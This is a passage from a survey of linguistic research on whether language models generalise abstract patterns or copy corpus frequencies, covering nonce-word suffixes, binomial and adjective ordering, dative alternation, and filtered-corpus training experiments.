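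Behaviour alone may not be enough to distinguish memory of individual words from abstract knowledge. Jian and Manning had made the reverse inference, concluding that GPT-2 learns classes of verbs before the peculiarities of single verbs. *Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026) examined this inference by simulating learners that store each verb's statistics separately and cannot transfer anything between verbs. In 85% of the runs with one such learner, differences between classes still appeared before differences within them. If pure memory can look like abstraction, a close match with a memory model is also weak evidence that abstraction is absent. Houghton and Kapatsinski add that the distinction may be ill-defined for a neural network, which encodes both kinds of knowledge in the same connections. Removing particular words from the corpus and retraining the model would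 at least show which of those words a choice depends on.

### Types, tokens and human judges

People seem to generalise differently from GPT-J. Earlier research had concluded that people extend a pattern according to how many different words show it (types), not how often those words occur (tokens). Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 native English speakers to choose between the two nouns for the same invented adjectives. Eleven people judged each adjective, and the majority's choice counted as the human answer. The researchers also tested GPT-4, which came out in 2023 and is now an old model too.

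| Agreement with the human majority | -ive | -ous |
|---|---|---|
| MGL, types | 72% | 56% |
| MGL, tokens | 68% | 52% |
| GCM, types | 76% | 64% |
| GCM, tokens | 70% | 52% |
| GPT-J | 63.2% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 40% |

The type-based GCM came closest to the human answers, and both language models did worse than all the simple models. Hofmann and colleagues argue that language models rely on token frequency and seem unable to disregard it, and that GPT-4 relies on it even more than GPT-J does.

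But the human answers are an unreliable standard for these two endings. The judges' agreement was 0.096 for -ive and 0.054 for -ous, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Thirteen judges favoured -ity for the -ous adjectives and nine favoured -ness. When the judges are this divided, replacing a few of them could reverse many of the majorities. With 50 adjectives, the margin of error is also about 14 percentage points, so GPT-4's 44% is consistent with the 50% expected from chance.

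GPT-4's result is also weakened by how it was obtained. Hofmann and colleagues had no access to the model's token probabilities, so they asked it which noun it preferred, and Hu and Levy's experiments showed that asking a model can give different results from comparing its probabilities. The claim that GPT-4 follows token frequency rests mostly on adjectives ending in -ous, where the token-based GCM matched 80% of GPT-4's choices and the type-based GCM matched 64%. For adjectives ending in -ive, none of the four simple models matched more than half of its choices.

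A separate test on real words also found this difference between people and GPT-J. Among 2,835 rare English words, people had rated those with recognisable parts, such as "precancellation", as more familiar than those without. GPT-J did not favour words with recognisable parts. Across 19,320 words, frequency in the Pile explained 75% of the variation in the log-probabilities GPT-J gave them, but only 37% of the variation in people's familiarity ratings.

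Even so, type frequency had some effect on GPT-2. In the artificial language, Kapatsinski varied the number of different first words in a group (its type frequency) while keeping the group's total frequency the same. GPT-2 relied more on the group when it had more members, though this effect was weaker than in the regression.

Researchers also disagree about how people form new words. Albright and Hayes found that a purely analogical model failed to predict people's past tenses for invented verbs, partly because it favoured implausible forms based on one very similar verb. They concluded that people use many rules with different degrees of confidence. Rácz and colleagues found a weakness in the rule-based MGL: people gave irregular past tenses to invented verbs such as "cheen", for which the MGL had found too few real verbs to form an irregular rule. The analogical model's reliance on one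 similar verb resembles what happens with "pepulative" once token counts are included.

### Later tests with invented words

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 extend the method to other kinds of word formation and to other languages. English speakers choose between "a" and "an" by the first sound of the next word, and *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) uses this choice to separate generalisation from a prior unusually clearly. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and the researchers had identified a direction in these numbers that carries information about the first sound. They built 500 artificial tokens, varied only this component and had three models translate a Chinese sentence containing the token into English. The tokens were absent from training, so the models could not have memorised articles for them.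 Varying the component still strongly shifted the choice of article in all three models. The effect was uneven and favoured "a", which is much more common than "an" in English. The models therefore generalised from sound and also had a prior that appears to come from overall frequency.

Other patterns depend on meaning. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) compares how people and models extend an invented verb from active sentences to passive ones. People could do this from the form of the sentences alone, but the language models succeeded only when the new verb could mean something similar to an existing verb. Analogy with known verbs would explain the models' results, since a new verb unlike any existing one in meaning has no obvious match.

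Analogy works less well for combinations of words. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) examines questions such as whether a counterfeit scarf is still a scarf. A program that reasoned only by analogy with familiar phrases, such as "counterfeit purse", got many cases right but not all. It did worse on new phrases than the best language model, and its successes and failures correlated poorly with that model's. A mechanism like the one GPT-J uses for suffixes probably does not explain every kind of generalisation.

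Speakers also have to learn which new forms to avoid. Most English speakers don't say "stealer" for a person who steals because they always hear "thief" instead, an effect linguists call preemption. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tested on both real and nonce words readily extend patterns to new words but do not show preemption. A model that has learned a pattern may therefore still produce forms that people would reject.

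The few comparisons in other languages give mixed results. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) describes a version of Berko's test in several languages with 30 invented words. The models' accuracy depended more on how many speakers a language had than on how complex its grammar was, which suggests that the amount of training text matters. The researchers made each word by changing the first consonant of a real one, so a model could have succeeded by copying the real word's pattern. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) describes a harder test. The researchers gave small models two forms of an invented Spanish verb whose stem changed in a way that real Spanish verbs do not (from "bus-" to "but-", for instance) and had them produce a third. None of the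 models generalised like the 107 Spanish speakers who had done the same task.

Models also invent words without being asked. *Synthetic Fluency* (2025), which examines translations into Irish by two models of the GPT-4 family, reports that one attempt at "windmill" was "gaothmhoill", a compound of the words for "wind" and "delay". The word is wrong, but the model applied an Irish rule for changing consonants inside compounds, which accounts for the *h* in the second half.

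*KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026), a set of tests built from 4,271 new Korean words, covers the most recent models. New Korean words are formed in many ways. "Gapbunssa", for example, which means a sudden awkward silence, keeps one syllable from each of three words. In one task, 21 models had to build real new words from their parts. GPT-5.6 sol's answers exactly matched the real word 63% of the time, compared with 44% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 16% for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the models produced a different word, they often still formed it by the same method.

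In another task, four copies of a model talked, without being told to invent a word, in a simulation of an online community where a real new word had arisen. Groups of GPT-5.6 sol settled on a shared name in every scenario and reproduced the real word 47% of the time. Groups favoured abbreviations more than single models did, and the results depended on how the researchers framed the interaction, so a model's preference for one way of making words varies with the situation.

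These words are a less strict test than "pepulative", because they exist and may be in the training data. Kim and colleagues limited this problem by giving each model only words it could not define without context. But a word that a model cannot define may still have been in its training data, so the model could have recalled some of the exact matches from there.

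## Choosing a word order

Word order offers a free choice between two options made of the same words. The binomial "bread and butter" means the same as "butter and bread", and "large wooden box" describes the same object as "wooden large box", although "wooden large box" sounds odd to most English speakers. The words are all familiar, so the frequency that matters is that of the combination. Research on the two constructions seems to disagree. Language models' choices between binomials appear to depend only on how often each order occurs, but models also choose well between adjective orders when they have never encountered the pair.

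### Separating a pair's history from general tendencies

Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025), in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences*, tested eight models on 594 binomials made of two nouns. The models ranged from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), to Llama-3 70B, with 70 billion. The researchers put "Next item:" before each binomial so that even the first noun had some context. They scored both orders and calculated the log-odds of the alphabetical order, which serves as a neutral reference.

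They wanted to predict these log-odds from three properties of each binomial. The observed preference is the proportion of the pair's occurrences in Google's phrase counts that are in alphabetical order. The overall frequency is the pair's total count in both orders. The abstract preference is the proportion in alphabetical order that general tendencies alone would predict.

*Generative and Item-Specific Knowledge of Language* (Morgan, 2016) describes this measure, which extends the statistical model Morgan and Levy used for their human experiment from seven weighted tendencies to ten. Three of the ten concern length and rhythm, one concerns word frequency, and six concern meaning. One of the six is the tendency to put events in the order they happen, as in "breakfast and dinner".

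Because the observed and abstract preferences often agree, Houghton and colleagues used a regression that includes both, with frequency as a control:

log-odds = *β*₀ + *β*₁ · abstract + *β*₂ · observed + *β*₃ · frequency + *β*₄ · (abstract × frequency) + *β*₅ · (observed × frequency)

A regression estimates each effect while holding the others constant. Suppose two equally frequent binomials both occur in alphabetical order 70% of the time, but the general tendencies favour that order for the first pair and oppose it for the second. A model that relies only on frequency should treat the pairs alike, while one that also uses the tendencies should favour alphabetical order more for the first pair, which would make *β*₁ positive.

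The last two terms test whether either influence changes with frequency. In an experiment that included pairs of intermediate frequency, Morgan confirmed that people gradually rely less on general knowledge and more on experience as a pair becomes more frequent. The same shift in a language model would make *β*₄ negative and *β*₅ positive.

| Model | Parameters | Effect of observed preference (*β*₂) | Effect of abstract preference (*β*₁), with 95% interval |
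|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 4.62 | −0.52 (−1.81 to 0.69) |
| OLMo 1B | 1 billion | 4.36 | 0.69 (−0.33 to 1.79) |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 5.34 | −0.89 (−2.17 to 0.29) |
| Llama-2 7B | 7 billion | 3.07 | 1.11 (−0.40 to 2.91) |
| OLMo 7B | 7 billion | 5.37 | −0.86 (−1.88 to 0.11) |
| Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | 5.64 | 0.23 (−0.92 to 1.42) |
| Llama-2 13B | 13 billion | 5.25 | 0.32 (−0.72 to 1.38) |
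| Llama-3 70B | 70 billion | 5.00 | 0.10 (−0.63 to 0.85) |

The observed preference had a clear effect in every model. For Llama-3 70B, a pair that occurs in alphabetical order 90% of the time has log-odds about 2.0 (0.4 × 5.00) higher than a pair the corpus splits evenly. That corresponds to a preference of about 88%, close to the corpus share. In seven of the eight models, all except Llama-2 7B, this effect was larger for more frequent pairs.

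The abstract preference had no detectable effect in any model, and there was no sign that it mattered more for rarer pairs. In Morgan and Levy's experiment, its effect on people's choices, measured in the same units, was 2.3 for familiar pairs and 1.5 for new ones. Seven of the eight intervals for the models lie entirely below 2.3, and six lie entirely below 1.5. The comparison is rough, because the human experiment used other pairs and an earlier version of the abstract measure, but it suggests that most of these models lack an effect as large as the human one, at least for pairs like these.

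Houghton and colleagues did find an effect of the abstract preference in a ninth model, a compressed version of Llama-2 13B, but they excluded the model because it was broken. It favoured "schools and synagogues" over the reverse with log-odds of more than 33, or over a hundred trillion to one. It also slightly preferred "error and trial", whereas the uncompressed model favoured "trial and error" by about three million to one. When the researchers asked it to describe a dream house, it repeated one phrase over and over. If they had looked only at the regression, they might have reported that compression brings out general knowledge.

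### Pairs the models had already seen

Houghton and colleagues conclude that the models' ordering preferences come only from experience with each pair. However, their list contains only pairs that appear at least 1,000 times in Google's books since 1900, because the observed preference is unreliable for rarer ones. They acknowledge that the study therefore cannot distinguish a model that never learned the general tendencies from one that learned them but does not use them for pairs it has seen.

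A pair that is rare for a person can be common for a language model. A pair with 1,000 occurrences in Google's corpus appears roughly twice per billion words. A college-age speaker would probably have encountered it once or not at all, while a trillion words of training data would contain it about 2,000 times. In the formula that treats general knowledge as a prior, with a weight *k* of 10, the prior contributes only 10/2,010 of the prediction after 2,000 occurrences, or about 0.5%. So a model could have learned the tendencies as well as people do and still show no measurable sign of them on these 594 pairs.

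This explanation fits the larger models better than GPT-2, which trained on far less text and also showed no effect.

Another weakness is that the phrase counts come from books, while most of the models' training text comes from the web. This mismatch probably didn't hide an effect of the abstract preference, though. If the book counts measure a model's experience poorly, some of the effect of that experience would appear in the regression as an effect of the abstract preference, because the two are correlated. The error would then make the abstract preference look more important than it is, but the study found that it had no effect.

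New binomials would be a better test, and Houghton and colleagues plan to run it on the OLMo models, whose training data is public.

### Direction and strength

If a model's choice of word order only reflects how often each order appears in text, the model should favor the more common order, and by the same margin. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested these two predictions separately in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*. They took 75 pairs of concepts, such as men and women, and found the usual words for them in eight languages, which gave 600 binomials. They then counted both orders of each binomial in large web corpora and compared each order's share with the probability it received from six open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

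They added 0.5 to the count of each order so that small counts would not produce a share of exactly 0 or 1. If a pair occurs three times, always in the same order, that order therefore gets a share of 3.5/4, or 87.5%.

Their main measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Let *P* be the corpus's division between the two orders, *Q* the model's division, and *M* the average of the two. Then

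*D*(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*)

where each sum covers the two orders. Suppose the corpus has one order 70% of the time and a model gives it 95%. The model has the right direction, but with natural logarithms the divergence is 0.059. If the corpus share is 55% and the model's is 45%, the model has the wrong direction, yet the divergence is only 0.005. A model can therefore do well on direction and badly on divergence, or the reverse.

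The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which had the lowest average divergence of the six models.

| Language | Same direction as the corpus | Average gap in share (percentage points) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81% | 16 | 0.053 |
| Indonesian | 79% | 23 | 0.088 |
| Arabic | 69% | 27 | 0.111 |
| Japanese | 82% | 16 | 0.069 |
| Chinese | 92% | 8 | 0.030 |
| Average of all eight | 79% | 19 | 0.076 |

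Yang and colleagues conclude that models reproduce the direction of a preference more reliably than its strength. Across the six models, average agreement on direction ranged from 73% to 79%. The models appear to do best in Chinese partly because Chinese pairs have a nearly fixed order, so a model that confidently picks the right direction will also be close on strength. English pairs are more evenly divided, so the fairly small gap in English is more informative.

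Some of the gap in strength may come from the wording of the prompts, so the gap alone does not show that the models misjudge how often people use each order. Yang and colleagues scored each pair after four prompts and pooled the results. The plainest prompt was "The phrase goes:", while another, "The more common way to say it is:", has only one right answer. If an order has a 70% share in the corpus, a model that gives it 99% after this second prompt has answered correctly but will score poorly on strength. The other two prompts were about what people always say and which order is conventional, so they also favour a one-sided answer.

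The corpora are also substitutes for the models' training data, which the developers have not published. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences between the web text in the corpora and the web text used for training.

Llama-3.1-8B's preferences in a language usually correlated best with that language's corpus, but they also correlated substantially with the corpora of other languages. The model may be applying tendencies it learned across languages, beyond what it learned from individual phrases. But the corpora also correlate with one another, so a model that learned each language separately would show some of the same pattern.

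### Preference strength inside a model

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the strength of the preference could be predicted from the internal numbers of one model, Qwen3-4B. This model represents each token as 2,560 numbers, which it updates in 36 successive steps, or layers. For each layer, the researchers trained a probe, a simple linear formula, to predict from these numbers how far a pair's corpus share was from 50%, in either direction. They tested each probe only on concepts that were not in its training data in any language. Otherwise, a probe trained on the German pair for "men and women", which has a strong preference, could have predicted the same for Russian from the concept alone.

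The best probe used numbers from a layer somewhat before the middle, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the corpus. A stricter version, which used only about 12 of the 2,560 numbers on average, still reached 0.52. A probe on the first layer with the same strict setting reached 0.37, which means much of the information was available before the model had done much processing.

The probes could also have predicted preference strength by recognising the language. Each probe covered all eight languages, and Chinese and Japanese pairs have more extreme preferences than the rest, so language alone would predict strength fairly well. Correlations calculated within each language would show how well the probes predict strength without this shortcut.

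A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, so Yang and colleagues also tested whether steering the model changed its preferences. They turned the probe's formula into a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers and added different amounts of it while the model scored each pair. The preferences changed most clearly in Indonesian and Russian. They changed little in Japanese and Chinese, where many were already close to 0% or 100%.

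Moving far in the direction that the probe links to strong preferences weakened the model's preferences, although the probe would suggest that it should strengthen them. For "men and women", moving the opposite way also weakened the preference. In Turkish, where the model originally preferred "women and men", it weakened that preference. The experiment shows that these internal numbers affect the choice of order, but moving along the direction doesn't simply raise or lower the strength of a preference. This may be because any large disturbance weakens the model's preferences, which the researchers could check by making changes of the same size in random directions.

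### Adjective order and pair counts

Jumelet and colleagues took 9,396 phrases from real sentences and measured how often a model gave the writer's adjective order a higher probability than the swapped order. They compared the Pythia models with simple rules, most of which pick an order using counts from the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. One rule instead puts the more subjective adjective first, based on a proposal from linguists that subjectivity explains the order people use.

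| How the order is chosen | Agreement with the writer |
|---|---|
| Pythia-12b, with the preceding part of the sentence | 91.7% |
| Pythia-12b, phrase alone | 88.1% |
| More frequent order of the two adjectives | 86.8% |
| More frequent order of the two adjectives with the noun | 76.7% |
| More subjective adjective first | 69.3% |
| Adjective that more often follows the preceding word | 61.7% |
| Adjective that more often stands before the noun goes last | 60.6% |
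| More frequent adjective first | 55.2% |

With the sentence as context, Pythia-12b scored 91.7%, about five points above the 86.8% from pair counts, which did not use context. Given only the phrase, it led by 1.3 points. Adding context corrected the model's choice for 6.5% of the phrases and made it wrong for about 3%. The content of the context also mattered, because the real context strengthened the preference for the writer's order in 65% of cases, while contexts taken from other sentences did so in 40%. Context can also change which order sounds natural, as when a speaker says "wooden large box" to contrast it with a plastic one.

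Pair counts therefore predict very well which order Pythia chooses, but they correlate only moderately with its log-odds, which measure the strength of the preference. Yang and colleagues found a similar result for binomials. Close agreement with the counts does not prove that the model relies on them, because a model that had learned a general pattern of adjective order would also usually choose the more frequent order.

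Agreement rose with model size from 85.0% for the smallest Pythia model and levelled off at about a billion parameters, although the preferences continued to grow stronger. Four newer open models, including OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3-8B, scored between 89% and 91%. Perfect agreement may be impossible, since the reference is only the order that one writer happened to use. Agreement was much lower for pairs that the Pile contains in both orders about equally often, where neither choice is wrong.

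### Testing pairs before the model has seen them

Adjective pairs that never occur in the training data are hard to find. Only 39 of the 9,396 pairs are missing from the Pile, which has about 300 billion tokens. Jumelet and colleagues could have looked for rarer pairs, but then they would have needed many people to judge which order is natural. They instead used the fact that every pair is unseen at the start of training. The creators of Pythia published checkpoints from throughout its training, and researchers can reconstruct which text the model had read by each one. The method has three steps:

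1. Count how often each adjective pair occurs in every batch of text during the first 10% of training, about 29 billion tokens.
2. For each checkpoint, group the pairs by how often the model has seen them so far: never, once, 2 to 10 times, or more than 10 times. Leave out any pair whose swapped order has already appeared.
3. Test the checkpoint on each group separately.

The same pair can therefore count as unseen at one checkpoint and familiar at a later one, and its natural order is known from the sentence it came from.

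Jumelet and colleagues did this for Pythia models with 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. On unseen pairs, agreement with the writer reached about 85%. A model that relied only on counts of the pair would have to guess, and would agree 50% of the time. The models therefore generalise adjective order, and learn to do so early. The 1.4-billion-parameter model's overall agreement had almost stopped rising after about 2,000 batches, or 1.4% of its training.

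Agreement on unseen pairs fell again at later checkpoints. Pairs leave the unseen group once they appear in the text, and the ones that remain are probably harder, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the models lost the ability. Agreement was also higher for pairs seen once than for unseen pairs, but Jumelet and colleagues found no clear improvement in individual pairs after their first appearance, so the groups may differ mainly in which pairs they contain.

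The result doesn't show what the models had learned. An unseen pair still consists of adjectives that the model has seen many times, often next to other adjectives. If "wooden" usually came last in those phrases, the model could put it last in a new one without having learned that words for materials generally follow words for size. The noun is also a clue, because "wooden box" may be familiar even if "large wooden" is not, and the rest of the sentence, which the test included, may be another. Judging by the table, no single clue could explain 85%, but several together might. All of these would count as generalisation, at different levels of abstraction. Jumelet and colleagues suggest removing every sentence with two adjectives from the corpus and training a new model, which would rule out the first explanation.

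### Why the results seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement is probably because the studies tested different items. Houghton and colleagues tested binomials that the larger models had probably seen thousands of times, while the strongest evidence for generalisation in adjectives comes from pairs the models had not seen. For adjective pairs they had seen, counts predicted the choice almost as well as the model did. Both results fit Morgan and Levy's idea that general knowledge works as a prior.

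Some evidence from inside the models also fits this account. Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models*, trained a probe to recognise the preposition "up" from a model's internal numbers and applied it to phrases such as "pick up". In OLMo 3 7B, "up" resembled the ordinary preposition less in phrases that were more frequent, and in phrases whose verb came with "up" more reliably. Both effects remained in this model when the probe was also trained on words such as "cup" and "puppy", where "up" has no meaning of its own. This makes it less likely that the effects arise only because "up" has a different meaning in common phrases. The researchers interpret them as a sign that the model stores frequent phrases partly as wholes. If the same is true of binomials, general tendencies would have little influence on a common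 one. The 2026 paper also describes the earlier binomial result more cautiously than the 2025 paper did, as an effect of item-specific frequency in a task where people show abstract preferences.

The constructions also differ in how much a word's position depends on the words around it. An adjective's position is fairly stable, so a model can learn where "wooden" goes from hundreds of other phrases. A noun's position in a binomial depends more on its partner. "Butter" comes second after "bread", but that doesn't help much in predicting where it would go with "jam". Morgan's general tendencies accounted for less than 40% of the variation in corpus preferences among the 594 binomials, and their predictions of a pair's share were off by about 17 percentage points on average. Still, an earlier version with seven tendencies predicted the more common order for 30 of 42 familiar binomials (71%),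 a rate similar to subjectivity's for adjectives. A model would therefore gain something by learning these tendencies, though perhaps less than by learning the positions of adjectives.

The two studies also looked for different things. Jumelet and colleagues counted any successful choice on an unseen pair as generalisation, whatever its basis. Houghton and colleagues tested for a particular combination of tendencies that Morgan and Levy had developed to describe English speakers. A language model that ordered new binomials by their similarity to stored ones, as GPT-J seems to do with suffixes, could generalise well and still show little effect of this measure. Some of the tendencies also depend on human judgement, such as which of two things is more central to a culture, and errors in the measure would push its estimated effect towards zero. Such errors can't be the whole explanation, since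 the earlier version of the measure predicted people's choices even after Morgan and Levy had controlled for observed frequency.

Researchers could resolve most of this by applying the checkpoint method to binomials. At each checkpoint they would know how often the model had seen a pair in each order, and they could repeat the regression for unseen, rare and common pairs. If the abstract preference predicts choices about unseen pairs and its effect shrinks as the counts rise, the models have learned the tendencies, and experience with particular pairs overrides them. If it has no effect even on unseen pairs, the models either have not learned the tendencies or rely on some other kind of generalisation. The first outcome seems more likely, because small Pythia models ordered unseen adjectives well and small models trained on edited text can learn to put short phrases first in another construction.

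## Training models with the evidence removed

As with adjective order, a model's choices can match corpus counts closely whether it copies frequent phrases or follows a general pattern. Researchers can separate the two by changing the training text and training a new model on it from scratch. Linguists call this controlled rearing or filtered corpus training. A typical experiment has four steps:

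1. Find the sentences that show the choice, using a search pattern or a parser (a program that labels grammatical structure).
2. Delete these sentences, or balance them by adding the opposite version of each.
3. Train one model on the edited corpus and another on the original, with the same design and the same amount of text.
4. Give both models the same test. Some studies also test a model that lost an equal amount of random text, in case any large deletion would have had the same effect.

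If the preference disappears, it depended on the removed sentences. If it survives, it may come from other sentences that show a related pattern (indirect evidence) or from a bias in the learner. To find out which, the researcher has to change the remaining evidence too. A preference that changes with this evidence comes from the data, while one that persists when all of it is balanced suggests a bias in the learner.

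### "A beautiful five days"

The phrase "a beautiful five days" is unusual because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) found 2,448 such phrases in BabyLM, a corpus of 100 million words. That is closer to the amount of language a person encounters than to the amount used to train a commercial model. They trained small models with and without these phrases, three times each, varying the random choices in training, such as the model's starting values.

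Their test has right answers, so it measures grammatical knowledge rather than free choice, but the method is the same for both. The test used 2,027 phrases that people had rated acceptable and that did not occur in the corpus. A model had to score each one above four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "a beautiful days". The score compared a phrase's probability with what the frequencies of its individual words would predict, so that a deletion could not change the result just by making some words rarer.

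Models trained on the full corpus were right 70% of the time, and models that had seen none of the phrases were right 47% of the time. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin flips. But all four involve the same correct phrase, so a model with random scores would rank it first among the five about 20% of the time. The 47% result is still far above that.

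Two further checks support the result. When the researchers changed every example in the corpus to an ungrammatical order, "five beautiful a days", the models did worse on that order (37%) than on the normal order (43%), which they had never seen. Other parts of English must therefore support the normal order. The search pattern might also have missed some examples, so the researchers changed 300 phrases in the full corpus to a wrong order. The models barely learned this order, so a few hundred missed examples probably don't explain the 47%.

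Misra and Mahowald then looked for the source of that support by removing related phrases as well. Removing phrases that treat a plural amount as a single unit, such as "a few days" or "six months is a long time", made the unseen phrases 36.5% less likely on average. Removing phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine" had almost no effect, although they look more similar to the target. In BabyLM, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numerals do, and scores fell substantially when the researchers deleted sentences until both followed equally often. Removing the same amount of random text lowered scores less, so the models had learned from particular kinds of indirect evidence, some of it quite superficial, such as which kinds of words follow "a" or "an".

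Variety in the training examples also helped. The researchers split the 2,448 examples into two equal halves, one with more varied adjectives, numerals and nouns than the other. Models trained on the more varied half generally gave new phrases higher scores. This is an effect of type frequency, which seemed to matter little in GPT-J's choice of suffixes.

### "Give her the ball" or "give the ball to her"

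"Give her the ball" and "give the ball to her" mean the same thing, so the choice between them is free. English speakers tend to put the shorter phrase first, which is why "she gave it to the boy in the red coat" sounds better than "she gave the boy in the red coat it". In *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 110 million parameters on 88 million words from BabyLM, using three seeds per corpus. They then scored 2,000 sentences in both forms and measured how the preference for the "give her the ball" form changed as the recipient's phrase became longer relative to the phrase for the thing given.

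Linguists call sentences of both forms datives. In the table, a negative number means that the models put the shorter phrase first, and zero means that length had no effect.

| Training corpus | Length effect |
|---|---|
| Original | −0.174 |
| Every dative appears in both forms | −0.081 |
| Every dative has the opposite form | −0.012 (not clearly different from zero) |
| No datives | −0.048 |
| No verbs followed by two phrases of any kind | −0.056 |

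The preference fell by about half with the balanced corpus and to nearly zero with the reversed corpus, as if direct and indirect evidence had cancelled out in the reversed case. If the models had only copied the datives they saw, the balanced corpus should have removed the preference and the reversed corpus should have reversed it. Models trained without any datives kept a little over a quarter of the preference, which is oddly less than those trained on balanced datives. Perhaps a model that has never seen "give her the ball" predicts such sentences too poorly to apply a general tendency to them.

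Missed datives are unlikely to explain the preference that remained. The researchers checked 4,000 supposedly dative-free sentences by hand and found one dative, which suggests that about 2,250 were left in the whole corpus. To offset these, they added the same number of reversed datives.

Yao and colleagues looked for the indirect evidence by taking the corpus without two-phrase verbs and sorting the phrases in every sentence by length. In the long-first version, "He uses a fork to eat the green melon from the shop" became "from the shop the melon green eat to uses a fork he". Models trained on short-first text had a length effect of −0.064. The effect was −0.017 when the direction of sorting was random and 0.010 for long-first text, neither clearly different from zero. Models trained on long-first text that also put the main word of each phrase last, as Japanese does, had an effect of 0.055,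 a real preference for putting the longer phrase first.

The preference therefore follows the general order of phrases in the corpus, so it can come from indirect evidence. The randomly sorted corpus favours neither order, so it comes closest to a test of the learner's own bias. Models trained on it had no detectable preference, though three seeds can't rule out a weak bias. Training on scrambled sentences might also have made models learn poorly in general, which would weaken any preference, but the long-first models predicted their own kind of text better than the random-order models did and still had less of a short-first preference.

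### When removing one option lowers the other

Removing the evidence for one option doesn't always help its competitor. Linguists who believe in preemption expect a child who keeps hearing "she made me laugh" to conclude that "she laughed me" is wrong. If so, a model that never sees "made me laugh" should assign "laughed me" a higher probability. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) tested this for six verbs in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, using models trained on 26 million words of conversation between children and their caregivers. For comparison, they trained other models after removing an equal number of the same verb's other uses. They trained each version with five random seeds.

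The result was mostly the opposite of the prediction. Models trained without "made me laugh" gave "laughed me" a lower probability. Training on one pattern seems to have made the other more likely, perhaps because verbs like "boil" occur in both. When Wang and colleagues removed the "made me" pattern for all verbs at once, the results shifted towards preemption, but the effects were weak.

Log-odds alone don't show whether each option became more or less likely after an edit to the training corpus. Suppose an edit lowers the log-probability of "she made me laugh" from −10 to −14 and that of "she laughed me" from −16 to −17. The log-odds in favour of the first sentence fall from 6 to 3, which makes the second look more likely than before, although it has become less likely too. After an edit that targets only one option, researchers should report the probability of each option separately.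 The dative experiments mostly avoid this problem because they removed or balanced both forms.

### Modifier order in noun phrases

English speakers say "those two dogs" and "two fluffy dogs", and rarely "two those dogs" or "fluffy two dogs". Most languages keep the adjective closest to the noun, then the numeral, then a demonstrative such as "those", whichever side of the noun each is on. People who learn an artificial language from phrases with only one modifier also tend to choose this order when they have to combine modifiers. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (August 2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, gave language models a similar task. They took 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and replaced each sentence that combined such modifiers with versions that kept only one per noun, so that "those two dogs" became "those dogs" and "two dogs".

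They trained models of 52, 110 and 350 million parameters with five seeds each and tested them on 150 sentence pairs. The models preferred the usual order in 76%, 73% and 70% of the pairs, from smallest to largest. The preference was strongest for a demonstrative with a numeral, at 94% in the two smaller sizes and 80% in the largest. It was weakest for a demonstrative with an adjective, the combination for which people's preference is usually strongest.

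One possible explanation is that models put a modifier closer to the noun if the two words often occur together. A standard measure of this is pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a modifier *m* and a noun *n* occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(*m*, *n*) = log [*P*(*m*, *n*) / (*P*(*m*) *P*(*n*))]

In the training corpus, the measure averaged 3.24 for adjectives, 2.59 for numerals and 0.82 for demonstratives, which matches the usual order. But it predicted the models' choices for individual phrases only 52–54% of the time, so it doesn't explain those choices.

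The filter also left in more closely related evidence, such as "the two dogs", because Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld did not count "the" and "a" as modifiers. "Those" appears in many of the same positions as "the", so a model could have learned the order from phrases with "the" and applied it to phrases with "those". This can't be the whole explanation, since "the fluffy dogs" should then have produced a strong preference for "those fluffy dogs" as well.

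The experiment shows that models can learn to prefer the usual order of modifiers without seeing those modifiers together. It doesn't show how much the removed phrases would have added, because the researchers report no model trained on the original corpus. It also doesn't show that the learner itself is biased toward the usual order. Showing that would require a corpus where the remaining evidence is balanced, for instance with "two the dogs" as common as "the two dogs".

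### Models trained on a known distribution

English text always contains more indirect evidence than a filter can remove. Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues, in *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, avoided this by building a language with a distribution they knew exactly. Its only sentences are the numbers from zero to two million in words, such as "one hundred and nine". They trained small models of about 6.3 million parameters on numbers drawn from various distributions, and compared the model's probabilities *p* with the true ones *q* using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical:

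*D* = Σ *q*(*x*) log [*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*)]

When every number was equally likely, training reduced the divergence from 0.23 to 0.004. The models also learned a distribution that rose and fell every ten numbers, because a number's last word usually shows where it is in the cycle. With a cycle of three, the divergence did not improve (0.69 before training and 0.73 after), and the models treated all numbers as about equally likely; the words for a number don't directly show whether it is divisible by three. A model may therefore fail to reproduce a frequency pattern in its training data if nothing in the wording reveals it.

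Even when all numbers were equally likely, the models gave too much probability to the numbers from one to ten and to multiples of ten, and most of all to "one". These numbers occur most often inside other numbers, as "forty" and "one" do in "forty one".

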